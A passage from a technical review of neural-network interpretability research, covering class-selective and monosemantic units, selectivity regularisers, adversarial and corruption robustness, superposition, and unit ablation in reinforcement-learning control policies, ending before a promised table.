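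In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best mixtures were about equally selective whatever the value of $\alpha$, so the regulariser may only have moved selectivity out of single units there. This makes sense near the output, because the final layer computes each class score from a fixed mixture of the activations before it, so an accurate classifier needs mixtures that separate the classes at that point.

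Even in earlier layers, the result is an average over as many mixtures as the layer has units, so a few strongly selective mixtures could remain while the average falls. The two checks make it unlikely that selectivity merely moved elsewhere in the networks, but they do not show that the networks work without selective single directions, counting mixtures as well as units.

### The first epoch of training

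If networks can do without selective units, it is unclear why they learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive and colleagues studied how selectivity develops to find out why. They trained ResNet-50 networks, whose layers form four successive groups, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each epoch.

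Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups within about the first fifth of the training images. Over the next few epochs it fell in the first three groups and stayed high in the fourth. Mean selectivity settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two groups, 0.4 in the third and 0.7 in the fourth.

Ranadive and colleagues then ablated feature maps at different points in training, either in order of selectivity or at random. In the first and third groups, removing the selective maps did more damage early in training than later, while the trend was less clear in the second. But in all three groups, removing maps at random did even more damage at every epoch, so the selective maps were never the most important ones. In the last group, removing the selective maps did more damage than random removal throughout training. The earlier finding that selective maps matter less in a fully trained ResNet-50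 therefore applies only to the first three groups.

The activations of early and late layers also resembled each other much more in the first few epochs than later in training. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network is nearly linear at this stage, and that selective units are crude shortcuts that later layers pick up and pass on.

To test whether the early rise matters, they applied the regulariser of Leavitt and Morcos to the first three groups at $\alpha = -20$, with five networks per condition. Networks regularised from the start did significantly worse on both training and validation images. Those regularised from any epoch between 1 and 5 did almost as well as networks without the regulariser, so the sensitive period was the first epoch.

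Selective units could still be dispensable later if they help a network find a good solution but are not an important part of it. However, the evidence does not fully support the paper's description of early selectivity as "essential to successful training". When Ranadive and colleagues switched the regulariser off after the first four epochs, learning was only delayed, and the networks caught up by about epoch 20. Networks that stayed under it from the start had still not recovered after 60 epochs.

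The harm also depended on a very strong regulariser. At $\alpha = -1$, regularising from the start made little difference. Leavitt and Morcos regularised their networks throughout training, and ResNet20 lost only about 2 points on CIFAR-10 with almost no selectivity. CIFAR-10 is an easier task than ImageNet, so this doesn't contradict the ImageNet result, but it does show that networks don't always need early selectivity.

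Strong regularisation may also disturb early learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At the start of training, a network that guesses uniformly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. At $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss, about as much as the cross-entropy itself.

Small batches could make this worse. Ranadive and colleagues trained in batches of 256 images, and a random batch of that size contains only about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most with a single image. If they computed the index from each batch, as Leavitt and Morcos did, the regulariser would have penalised units for responding differently to any two images, whatever their classes.

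Two of their other results also point to a general disturbance. Raising selectivity in the first epochs hurt the networks too, and both raising and lowering it at that stage made them predict a few classes too often. The smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, had no early rise in selectivity in their first two groups, but regularising them from the start still did harm. A useful control would be to apply an equally strong penalty to another property of the units, such as the size of their activations, during the first epoch.

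### Inhibiting monosemantic neurons in language models

A similar dispute about language models concerns monosemantic neurons. The image results do not settle it, because such neurons need not prefer any class.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. As evidence, they disabled neurons that respond to French in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The loss on French text rose less in the larger models. This result could also occur if large models have more neurons for French, so that the others compensate for a disabled one.

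They then inhibited such neurons during training, in models of up to 88 million parameters. They prove that simply silencing a neuron whenever it responds to its feature is counterproductive because it makes the network more monosemantic. Their method instead aims to make the neuron respond less to the feature and to make later layers less dependent on it.

In their 2025 follow-up, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang and colleagues extended this to larger models. Although the title mentions pre-trained models, they trained new Pythia models from scratch, with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They stopped after 14,300 steps, a tenth of the usual number. In the two middle layers, they used their monosemanticity score to select the most unusual 2% of outputs and added a small penalty for each:

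$$\log\,(z - \bar z)^2,$$

where $z$ is the neuron's output and $\bar z$ its average. They compared these models with ordinary ones and with models trained with dropout. The table shows the average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge and SciQ, which cover science, and PIQA, which covers everyday physical knowledge. In the five-shot tests, the prompt included five solved examples.

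| Model and test (Wang and colleagues) | Ordinary training | Dropout | Inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million, no examples | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| 410 million, no examples | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 2.8 billion, no examples | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| 70 million, five examples | 39.1% | 39.3% | 40.9% |
| 410 million, five examples | 44.2% | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| 2.8 billion, five examples | 46.7% | 46.8% | 47.1% |

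Inhibition improved the average in all six comparisons with ordinary training, but only by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues give a single score for each setting and don't estimate how much it would vary if they retrained the model. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so even a fixed model's score of 64% has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

The ARC-Challenge scores are especially weak evidence. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%, and every model scored below that. On the easier ARC questions, where all the models did much better than chance, inhibition lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, by up to 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that monosemantic neurons work like rote memory, which helps with easy tasks and hinders hard ones, but below-chance scores cannot show an advantage on hard tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, nearly all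 scores were also at or below chance, and Wang and colleagues do not firmly attribute the gains there to inhibition.

The method of inhibition also matters. When they used their 2023 method in the same short training runs, the smallest model's average accuracy on the tests without examples fell by 16% in relative terms. They think this happened because the method relies on a neuron's response already being useful, which is often untrue early in training.

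It is also unclear how much the penalty acts on monosemantic neurons specifically. Wang and colleagues measured how often an output selected for inhibition came from text without the neuron's best-matching feature. In the smallest model, with 1% of outputs selected, this happened 5.2% of the time when the features were natural languages and 67% when they were programming languages. The gains could therefore come partly from discouraging extreme activations in general.

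### Encouraging them instead

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of research on how networks work internally, whether to inhibit or encourage monosemantic neurons "remains unsettled". The main argument for encouraging them in language models comes from *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024). In that paper, Yan and colleagues added a regulariser to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people preferred. The regulariser makes the activations of different neurons less correlated. They reported better results on three datasets and a larger gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they found no clear relationship between monosemanticity and model size. They used only Llama models and trained them on limited data.

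These results do not directly contradict the gains from inhibition. Yan and colleagues use low correlation as a proxy for monosemanticity, but two neurons can be uncorrelated even if each responds to several unrelated features. Wang and colleagues penalise large departures from a neuron's average. A model's neurons could usually stay close to their averages and also be uncorrelated with one another, so both regularisers could help the same model. Neither experiment isolates the effect of monosemanticity.

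Researchers can check monosemanticity more directly in very small models. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), Jermyn and colleagues trained networks on artificial inputs in which few features were present at once. They made these networks much more monosemantic without raising the loss, by steering training towards a different solution. This suggests that monosemanticity need not reduce performance, at least in such simple settings. In the more monosemantic solutions, the constant $b$ that each neuron adds to its total was moderately negative, so a neuron stayed inactive unless its input was strong. Adding neurons to each layer also made the networks more monosemantic, but required more computation.

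Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, give a reason specialised neurons might be useful. They trained networks with one hidden layer to predict a number from inputs that fell into 25 clusters, with a different rule for each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels, but many neurons specialised, meaning that their weights matched the features that identify one cluster and determine its answer. In a network with ordinary neurons, 16% of the active ones specialised, and two thirds of those got more than half their total squared activation from their own cluster. A neuron that responded equally to all clusters would get 4% from each. With neurons that multiply two weighted sums, 44% specialised, and 96% of those exceeded the same one-half threshold.

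The networks also needed less data than a method that learns one set of features for all clusters, and in further experiments this advantage grew with the number of clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove a version of this result, in which a network with limited weights can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in the number of clusters, while the other method needs more than any polynomial number.

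They also prove that, if the starting weights are small, each neuron matches a single cluster early in training, while the neurons are learning almost independently. This may be related to the early selectivity in ResNet-50, but the theorem is about a two-layer network, and it describes the neurons' weights, not how exclusively the neurons respond. They also compare two learning methods rather than networks with and without specialised neurons. Training the same network with a penalty on specialisation would test whether the advantage depends on it.

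Training can also change which parts of a network matter without making its neurons more monosemantic. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports this for vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet classes with topographic training, which encourages neighbouring units to respond in similar ways. The study's measure of monosemanticity counted only the 100 classes as concepts, so it could have missed neurons that became more selective for textures or parts.

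## Testing robustness to corrupted and adversarial inputs

The last of the three experiments also relies on the selectivity regulariser, which produces networks that differ mainly in how selective their units are. Leavitt and Morcos (2020, revised 2021) tested such networks on altered images in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*. They used ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, again with 20 random seeds per setting (five for ResNet50). Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to ordinary corruption but less robust to adversarial attack.

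### Two ways to alter an image

Leavitt and Morcos used two standard test sets for ordinary corruption. CIFAR10C contains CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, and Tiny ImageNetC contains small ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds. The corruptions include changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, and the speckled noise seen in photographs taken in poor light. Each corruption comes at five severities, so Tiny ImageNetC has 75 conditions, and they averaged accuracy over all of them.

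The corrupted images are the same for every network, whereas an attacker tailors each adversarial image to one network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

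$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\right).$$

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 pixel values. Suppose the loss changes by 0.01 per unit of change in each value, and an attacker moves every value by 0.004. If every move increases the loss, the total increase is about $12{,}288 \times 0.004 \times 0.01 \approx 0.49$. If the moves are in random directions, their effects mostly cancel out, and the loss typically changes by only about $\sqrt{12{,}288} \times 0.004 \times 0.01 \approx 0.004$. The adversarial change therefore affects the loss about 110 times as much as a typical random change, although both move each pixel value by the same amount.

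Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right).$$

The operation $\Pi$ limits each pixel's change from its original value to at most $\epsilon$. PGD is usually the stronger attack because it adjusts the perturbation as the harmful direction changes between steps.

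Leavitt and Morcos used a PGD step size of 0.0001 and a perturbation limit of 16/255, or about 0.063. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 40-step attack can change each value by at most 0.004, or about 1/255. Reaching the limit would take more than 600 steps, so a 40-step attack is much weaker than the limit would allow.

### Opposite effects on the two kinds of robustness

Without the regulariser, ResNet18 classified 13.5% of the corrupted Tiny ImageNetC images correctly. Accuracy rose as selectivity fell, and reached 17% at $\alpha = -2.0$. Lower selectivity helped with all 15 kinds of corruption in ResNet18, 14 of 15 in ResNet50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet20. Raising selectivity made little difference to ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images until $\alpha = 1.0$, and then lowered it. The drop was larger in ResNet20.

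Lowering selectivity also improved ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, which could explain some of its gain on corrupted ones. But that improvement is too small to explain all of it. Without the regulariser, accuracy on corrupted images was about 26% of accuracy on clean images. At $\alpha = -2.0$ it was about 32%, even if clean accuracy there was as high as the 53.6% reached at $\alpha = -1.0$. Leavitt and Morcos made a similar adjustment for clean accuracy, and the benefit of lower selectivity remained in all three networks.

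The adjusted scores also misleadingly make very selective versions of ResNet18 look robust. A network that guesses at random among 200 classes gets 0.5% accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, so its adjusted score is a perfect 1.

The gain is consistent but small, and the best networks still misclassified 83% of the corrupted images. Some of these errors may occur because Tiny ImageNetC uses different photographs from the Tiny ImageNet test set.

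The order reversed under stronger adversarial attacks. Less selective networks were still ahead when the changes were very small, because they had higher clean accuracy, but more selective networks kept more of their accuracy as the attacks grew stronger and overtook them. This happened with both FGSM and PGD in ResNet18 and ResNet50. ResNet20 showed the same pattern except at the two highest selectivity settings, where the regulariser had already greatly reduced clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy cannot explain this result, because the more selective networks had lower clean accuracy.

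Leavitt and Morcos conclude that changing selectivity can improve robustness to either corrupted or adversarial inputs, but not both at once. They cite several other methods that improved both. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also describes cases where a similar trade-off does not hold, depending on how separable the features are, but its analysis concerns misleading correlations in the training data, not blur or noise.

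Selectivity made no clear difference to accuracy on "natural" adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs chosen because a particular model misclassifies them. Leavitt and Morcos took 2,957 such photographs from ImageNet-A, covering the 74 classes it shares with Tiny ImageNet, and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. For both ResNet18 and ResNet50, accuracy was similar across all values of $\alpha$. The advantage of selective networks therefore seems to be specific to attacks that use gradients.

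### Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network appears to resist gradient-based attacks only because its gradients are uninformative. For example, a unit that outputs zero for an image usually has a gradient of zero too, so the attacker gets no information about how to activate it. Changes to the image that cause errors may still exist, but the attack can't find them. This problem is worth checking for in selective networks, since their units may output zero for many images.

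Leavitt and Morcos checked for gradient masking by creating adversarial images on networks trained without the regulariser and testing the other networks on them. These attacks do not use the tested network's gradients, so masked gradients cannot interfere with them. The more selective networks still did better on the strongly altered images, so masking does not fully account for their advantage.

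This check also has a weakness. An attack made for one network may fail on another simply because the two work differently, and strong regularisation could make networks less like the unregularised ones. An attack that queries each network directly without using gradients would be a better test.

### Training for robustness and measuring selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos also ran the experiment in reverse, using training methods that improve robustness and then measuring selectivity. AugMix trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations and encourages it to give consistent answers for different versions of the same image. It lowered mean selectivity about as much as the regulariser does at $\alpha = -0.1$ or $-0.2$, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. (The paper describes AugMix as a method for improving worst-case robustness, but this appears to be a slip, since the experiment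 uses it to test the link with average-case robustness.)

Adversarial training on PGD images instead made networks more selective, and stronger attacks during training increased selectivity further. Stronger attacks also produced more dead units, which score 0 for selectivity, so the trend became clear only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded them.

They say that selectivity and robustness each causally affect the other. The regulariser experiments support a causal effect of selectivity, or at least of the regulariser. The reverse tests are weaker evidence because AugMix and adversarial training change many things about a network. For instance, adversarial training might silence some units completely and others for most images, which alone would raise the class index of the surviving units.

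### The proposed explanation

Leavitt and Morcos made three further measurements to explain why selective networks resist attack. Each measurement is sound, but its link to robustness is an inference.

They began with how sensitive a network's outputs are to its input. The input–output Jacobian is a table of gradients,

$$J_{ci} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i},$$

where $z_c$ is the score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is a pixel value. A small change $r$ in the image changes the scores by about $Jr$. The norm of the Jacobian, a measure of its overall size, fell as selectivity rose in all three networks. Leavitt and Morcos infer that selective networks are harder to attack because their outputs are more stable.

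A small Jacobian doesn't guarantee robustness to adversarial attacks. Halving all of a network's scores would halve its Jacobian, but the network would give the same answers and the same adversarial images would fool it. How much an attacker has to change an image depends on the margin between the top two scores as well as on the gradient. The Jacobian also fits the corruption results poorly. A network with a large Jacobian should be more sensitive to small random noise, yet the less selective networks were more robust to corruption. Severe corruptions may be too large for the Jacobian's linear approximation, so the two findings do not contradict each other, but the Jacobian can explain at most the adversarial half of the trade-off.

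The second measurement concerned how consistently an attacker can disturb each unit. For every unit and image, they calculated the size of the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. They then divided the standard deviation of these sizes across images by their mean:

$$CV_u = \frac{\sigma_u}{\mu_u}.$$

A unit with gradient sizes of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images has a $CV_u$ of 0, while a unit with sizes of 0, 0, 0 and 4 has the same mean but a $CV_u$ of 1.73. Leavitt and Morcos also calculated the variation across the units in each layer. Both kinds of variation were higher in selective networks, although the variation across units was less consistent in ResNet18's later layers. They infer that an attacker can reliably disturb fewer units in these networks.

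This inference is questionable because FGSM and PGD compute a new gradient for every image, so an attack only needs some units that are easy to disturb on that particular image. Part of the variation also follows almost automatically from selectivity, because a unit that is inactive for most classes has a gradient of zero on most images. This gives it a high $CV_u$ whether or not the network is robust.

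Finally, Leavitt and Morcos measured the dimensionality of each layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of units that varies most across images, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They counted how many of these combinations, called components, were needed to explain 95% of the variance and divided by the total number of dimensions. If the components of a four-unit layer explain 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the first three explain 96%, so the score is 0.75.

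More selective networks had lower-dimensional activations in the first nine or so layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted the activations for each altered image from those for its clean version and measured the dimensionality of the differences. It was higher in less selective networks, and in early layers adversarial images produced a larger increase than corrupted ones. The results were similar with thresholds of 90% and 99%, and with a measure that does not assume the activations lie along straight directions.

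They suggest that a less selective network has a larger "attack surface" because an attacker can push its activations in more directions that affect its answer. They did not test whether those directions affect the answer, which would require removing particular directions from the change in activations and checking whether the attack still works.

Another, simpler explanation for the gap between attacks and corruptions is that the dimensionality score pools the changes from many images. If an attacker shifts a different unit in each of 100 images, the pooled changes have about 100 dimensions even though each image's change has only one. Attacks differ from image to image, whereas brightening every image may shift all their activations in similar ways. Attacks would then score higher even if they didn't disturb more directions in any single image.

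### Monosemantic features and noisy data

A more recent paper, *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that monosemantic features made image classifiers more robust to noise. This appears to contradict the corruption result.

They started with a ResNet-18 trained without labels to give similar features to different versions of the same photograph. They then obtained monosemantic features in two ways. One was to repeat the training while preventing the final features from being negative, which makes most of them zero for any given image. The other was to train a sparse autoencoder on the original network, a second, smaller model that re-expresses the activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Finally, they trained a simple classifier on each set of features, keeping the features fixed.

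The table shows test accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, after training the classifier with different shares of wrong labels.

| Features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative training | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

A network can still learn when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over 99 classes. The correct label appears on 10% of a class's images, and each wrong label on only about 0.9%.

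This is robustness to mistakes in the training data, with unaltered test images, which differs from the kind Leavitt and Morcos tested. It is closer to resistance to memorisation, as is another result from the same paper, in which the non-negative constraint improved accuracy by 3.9 points when only 10% of the training images were available.

The input-noise tests are directly comparable to Leavitt and Morcos's. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on clean images and tested it on noisy ones. Both sets of monosemantic features did better than the ordinary ones, and the advantage grew with the noise. Their selectivity score is also similar to the class index. It is the share of the images activating a feature that belong to the most common class among them. More class-selective features therefore went with higher average-case robustness, the opposite of what Leavitt and Morcos found.

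Both results could be right, because the interventions differ. The regulariser changes selectivity throughout a network, including early layers where a unit may need to respond to many classes. Zhang and colleagues changed only the final features that the classifier receives. Their methods also set many weak activations to zero, which could remove small disturbances from noise before they reach the classifier. If so, the benefit would come from sparsity, whether or not the remaining features preferred one class. They report no adversarial attacks in these experiments, so the results don't measure worst-case robustness.

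Zhang and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. It considers a network that must tell which of two quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is larger, but can store only one number. A monosemantic feature stores $x_1$ and a polysemantic one stores $x_1 - x_2$. They prove that the polysemantic feature separates the two classes better when the labels are correct, but the monosemantic one separates them better when between 25% and 50% of the labels are wrong. Their measure of separation, the distance between the class means divided by the product of the two standard deviations, is not the same as accuracy. The sign of $x_1 - x_2$ still gives the correct answer however many training labels are wrong, and a classifier with enough examples could learn to use it as long as most of the labels are right.

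### Superposition and adversarial attacks

Another line of research connects adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. A later layer that reads feature $j$ gets

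$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. But if 100 features each overlap with the cat feature by 0.1, an attacker who activates each at a strength of only 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

A layer can have low class selectivity without superposition. For example, two features in a two-unit layer can lie along the orthogonal directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, so they don't interfere even though both units respond to both features. Similarly, a layer with one unit for each kind of edge has no superposition but low class selectivity. Evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable would therefore be consistent with the finding that selective networks resist attack, but would not confirm it.

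Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small models that compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the models used more superposition and were more vulnerable to attack, except that vulnerability dropped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition at a given level of feature activity.

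Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a realistic network, so there they could test only whether adversarial training changes it. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet18 networks more accurately. They took this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. However, Leavitt and Morcos cite studies in which adversarial training reduced the dimensionality of activations, and that alone could make them easier to reconstruct.

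Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compressed evidence about many classes into fewer dimensions and predicted the most effective attack from the overlaps between class directions. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the changes PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored 0. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

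Attacks also transferred between models 98% of the time when the data forced the models to arrange their features in nearly the same way, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements could vary freely. This makes the weakness in the check for gradient masking more serious. A selective network might withstand attacks made on an unregularised one only because its features are arranged differently.

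The image classifiers gave more limited support. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. The overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. These correlations describe the form of successful attacks but don't measure how easily attacks succeed. Networks with a ten-dimensional layer could still be fooled, and Stevinson and colleagues accept that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

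They also trained networks without the narrow layer and used weight decay to reduce the number of components that explain 95% of the variance. As this number fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Lower dimensionality went with more interference here, whereas Leavitt and Morcos found lower dimensionality in the networks that resisted attack better. Both studies use the same threshold, but Leavitt and Morcos found their effect mainly in early layers, while the interference measure applies to the class scores at the end of the network. Dimensionality alone also does not measure how much the features overlap, since a layer with few dimensions may represent few features.

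Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features and calculated each one's share $p_i$ of the total activation. They then defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

and superposition as $F/N$ for a layer of $N$ units. Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6.

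Adversarial training increased the effective number of features on tasks with two classes, at most doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attack, while one without it has to drop some. That would fit the ResNet18 result from Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes.

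In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of features in early layers but increased it sharply in deeper ones. Leavitt and Morcos found that adversarial training on the same dataset raised class selectivity in ResNet20. The networks and attacks differed, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a network can become more class-selective while some of its layers use more superposition.

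## Moving the test to control policies: the 2020 study

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen moved the ablation experiment from classifiers to trained policies. They removed groups of units from networks that swing up and balance a pole, and recorded the return after each removal. They also recorded how closely individual units followed the policy's actions. Actions thus replaced classes, return replaced accuracy, and a sequence of states replaced a set of test images, though none of these is an exact equivalent.

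### Actions, returns and sequences of states

A class is a property of the input, so a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone removes half the network. Removing units can change an action, however, because the action is the network's own output. The policy also computes the action directly from the units in the last hidden layer, so some link between those units and actions is built in.

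Accuracy has the same meaning in every classification task, but return depends on how the designers of a task chose to reward it. Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* describes the standard version of one of the three tasks, in which a policy must swing a pole upright by twisting it at a fixed pivot. The reward at each step is

$$r = -(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,\tau^2),$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright in radians, $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity and $\tau$ the torque. The best possible reward is zero. A pole that hangs still earns $-\pi^2 \approx -9.87$ per step, or about −1,974 over an episode of 200 steps. On this scale, a policy with half the return of another is the better of the two, so percentages of the intact return are not comparable across tasks. Each episode also starts at a random angle, and a policy that starts with the pole hanging down will earn less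 than one that starts with it nearly upright. To measure the effect of an ablation, an experimenter has to use the same starting angles for both policies or average over many episodes.

The third substitution causes the most trouble, because a policy $\mu$ helps to determine its own inputs:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \mu(s_t)),$$

where $f$ stands for the physics of the task. Removing a unit changes $\mu$, which changes the next state and every state after it. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, point out that most training methods assume independent examples, which states gathered one after another are not. They dealt with this during training by storing past steps and drawing from the store at random. That does not help with measuring the return, which depends on the whole sequence.

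Feedback can amplify the damage from an ablation, but it can also hide it. Suppose a pole's tilt would grow by 10% per step without control, and the intact policy's push removes 20% of the tilt at each step. The tilt is then multiplied by 0.9 per step and soon vanishes. If an ablation weakens the push by 40%, the factor becomes $1.1 - 0.12 = 0.98$, and the tilt still dies away. If it weakens the push by 60%, the factor is $1.1 - 0.08 = 1.02$, and after 100 steps the tilt is seven times as large. The first ablation barely reduces the return and the second makes the pole fall, although their effects on each push differ only moderately. A small loss of return is therefore weak evidence that the removed units did little.

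### The agents and the ablations

Meyes, Schneider and Meisen trained one agent for each of three tasks:

- Cart-pole swing-up. This is the task with the hanging pole and the cart on a rail.
- Pendulum swing-up. This is the task with the fixed pivot.
- Cart-pole balance. The pole starts upright, and the policy only has to keep it from falling.

They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the method that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced. DDPG trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and it gives exactly one action for each state. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward (with later rewards counting for less) if the actor takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Training adjusts the actor's weights $\theta^\mu$ in the direction

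$$\nabla_{\theta^\mu} J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\; \nabla_{\theta^\mu}\, \mu(s)\right].$$

The first factor gives the change in action that would raise the critic's estimate, and the second gives the change in weights that would produce that change in action. During training, random noise added to the actions makes the agent try alternatives. After training, the actor runs alone and without noise, so the ablations concern only the actor. Its layers of 400 and 300 units match those in the design by Lillicrap and colleagues, which also uses a tanh function to keep each action between −1 and 1.

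The experiment had five steps:

1. Run the intact actor for an episode and record its return, its actions and the activation of every unit at every time step.
2. Choose a window of neighbouring units in one layer and set them to zero.
3. Run an episode with the damaged actor and record the same things.
4. Restore the units, move the window along the layer and repeat.
5. Repeat with windows of other sizes, from 5% to 90% of the layer.

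In the 400-unit layer, the smallest window covers 20 units and the largest covers 360. The study removed units only in groups, so it is closer to the group removals by Hayne and colleagues than to the unit-by-unit test by Morcos and colleagues.

The number of windows in the paper does not match the procedure it describes. A window of 20 units that moves ten units at a time fits into a layer of 400 units

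$$\frac{400 - 20}{10} + 1 = 39$$

times, but the paper gives 29. That would be correct for 20 units in the 300-unit layer, so it may be a simple slip. If the experiment really used only 29 windows in the larger layer, it covered the first 300 units and never removed the last 100 at this window size. The windows also overlap by half. Most units therefore appear in two of them, and the 39 results contain less independent evidence than their number suggests.

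### How much damage the ablations did

The damage in cart-pole swing-up depended strongly on which units were removed. Some ablations had no effect on the actor's ability to solve the task, while others cut its return to about half the intact value of 886.4. This happened in both the first and second layers.

Two ablations each halved the return but caused different failures. Both actors could still swing the pole up and hold it briefly, but they could not keep it there, so the ablations had not weakened every skill equally. With units missing from the first layer, the actor dropped the pole and tried again. With units missing from the second layer, the pole fell and spun at high speed until the episode ended.

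The return hides this just as overall accuracy hides damage to single classes. The stages of an episode might therefore be a better counterpart to classes than the actions, since swing-up, stabilising and balancing place different demands on the policy. However, unlike an ablated classifier, which still receives the pictures of every class, a policy that can't swing the pole up never reaches the balancing stage, so an experimenter can't tell from the episode whether it could still balance.

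### The activation–action correlation

To describe what individual units were doing, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen correlated each unit's activation with the action over an episode. For unit $i$ with activation $h_{i,t}$ at time $t$, and action $a_t$, the standard formula is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_t (h_{i,t} - \bar h_i)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (h_{i,t} - \bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}},$$

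where $\bar h_i$ and $\bar a$ are averages over the episode. A unit that rises in exact proportion to a push to the right scores 1, and one that rises in proportion to a push to the left scores −1.

Neither the correlation nor the class selectivity index depends on the scale of a unit's responses, but adding a constant to every activation changes only the index. The correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a hard push in either direction and 0 for no push. If left pushes, right pushes and no push are equally common, the unit's correlation with the action is zero, although its activation shows whether the policy is pushing.

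The correlation is undefined for any unit whose activation never changes, including every ablated unit, because the denominator is zero. If an analysis counts these undefined correlations as zero, removing 90% of a layer will make its average correlation look weak even when the remaining units correlate strongly with the action.

The paper summarises the correlations in a layer by their mean and variance. The mean alone can be very misleading. If half the units have a correlation of +1 and the other half −1, the mean is

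$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

and the variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-0)^2 = 1.$$

Every unit in this layer is perfectly tuned to one direction of push, yet the mean is the same as in a layer where no unit is related to the action. The variance distinguishes these two cases, but not all others. The table shows five idealised layers of 400 units.

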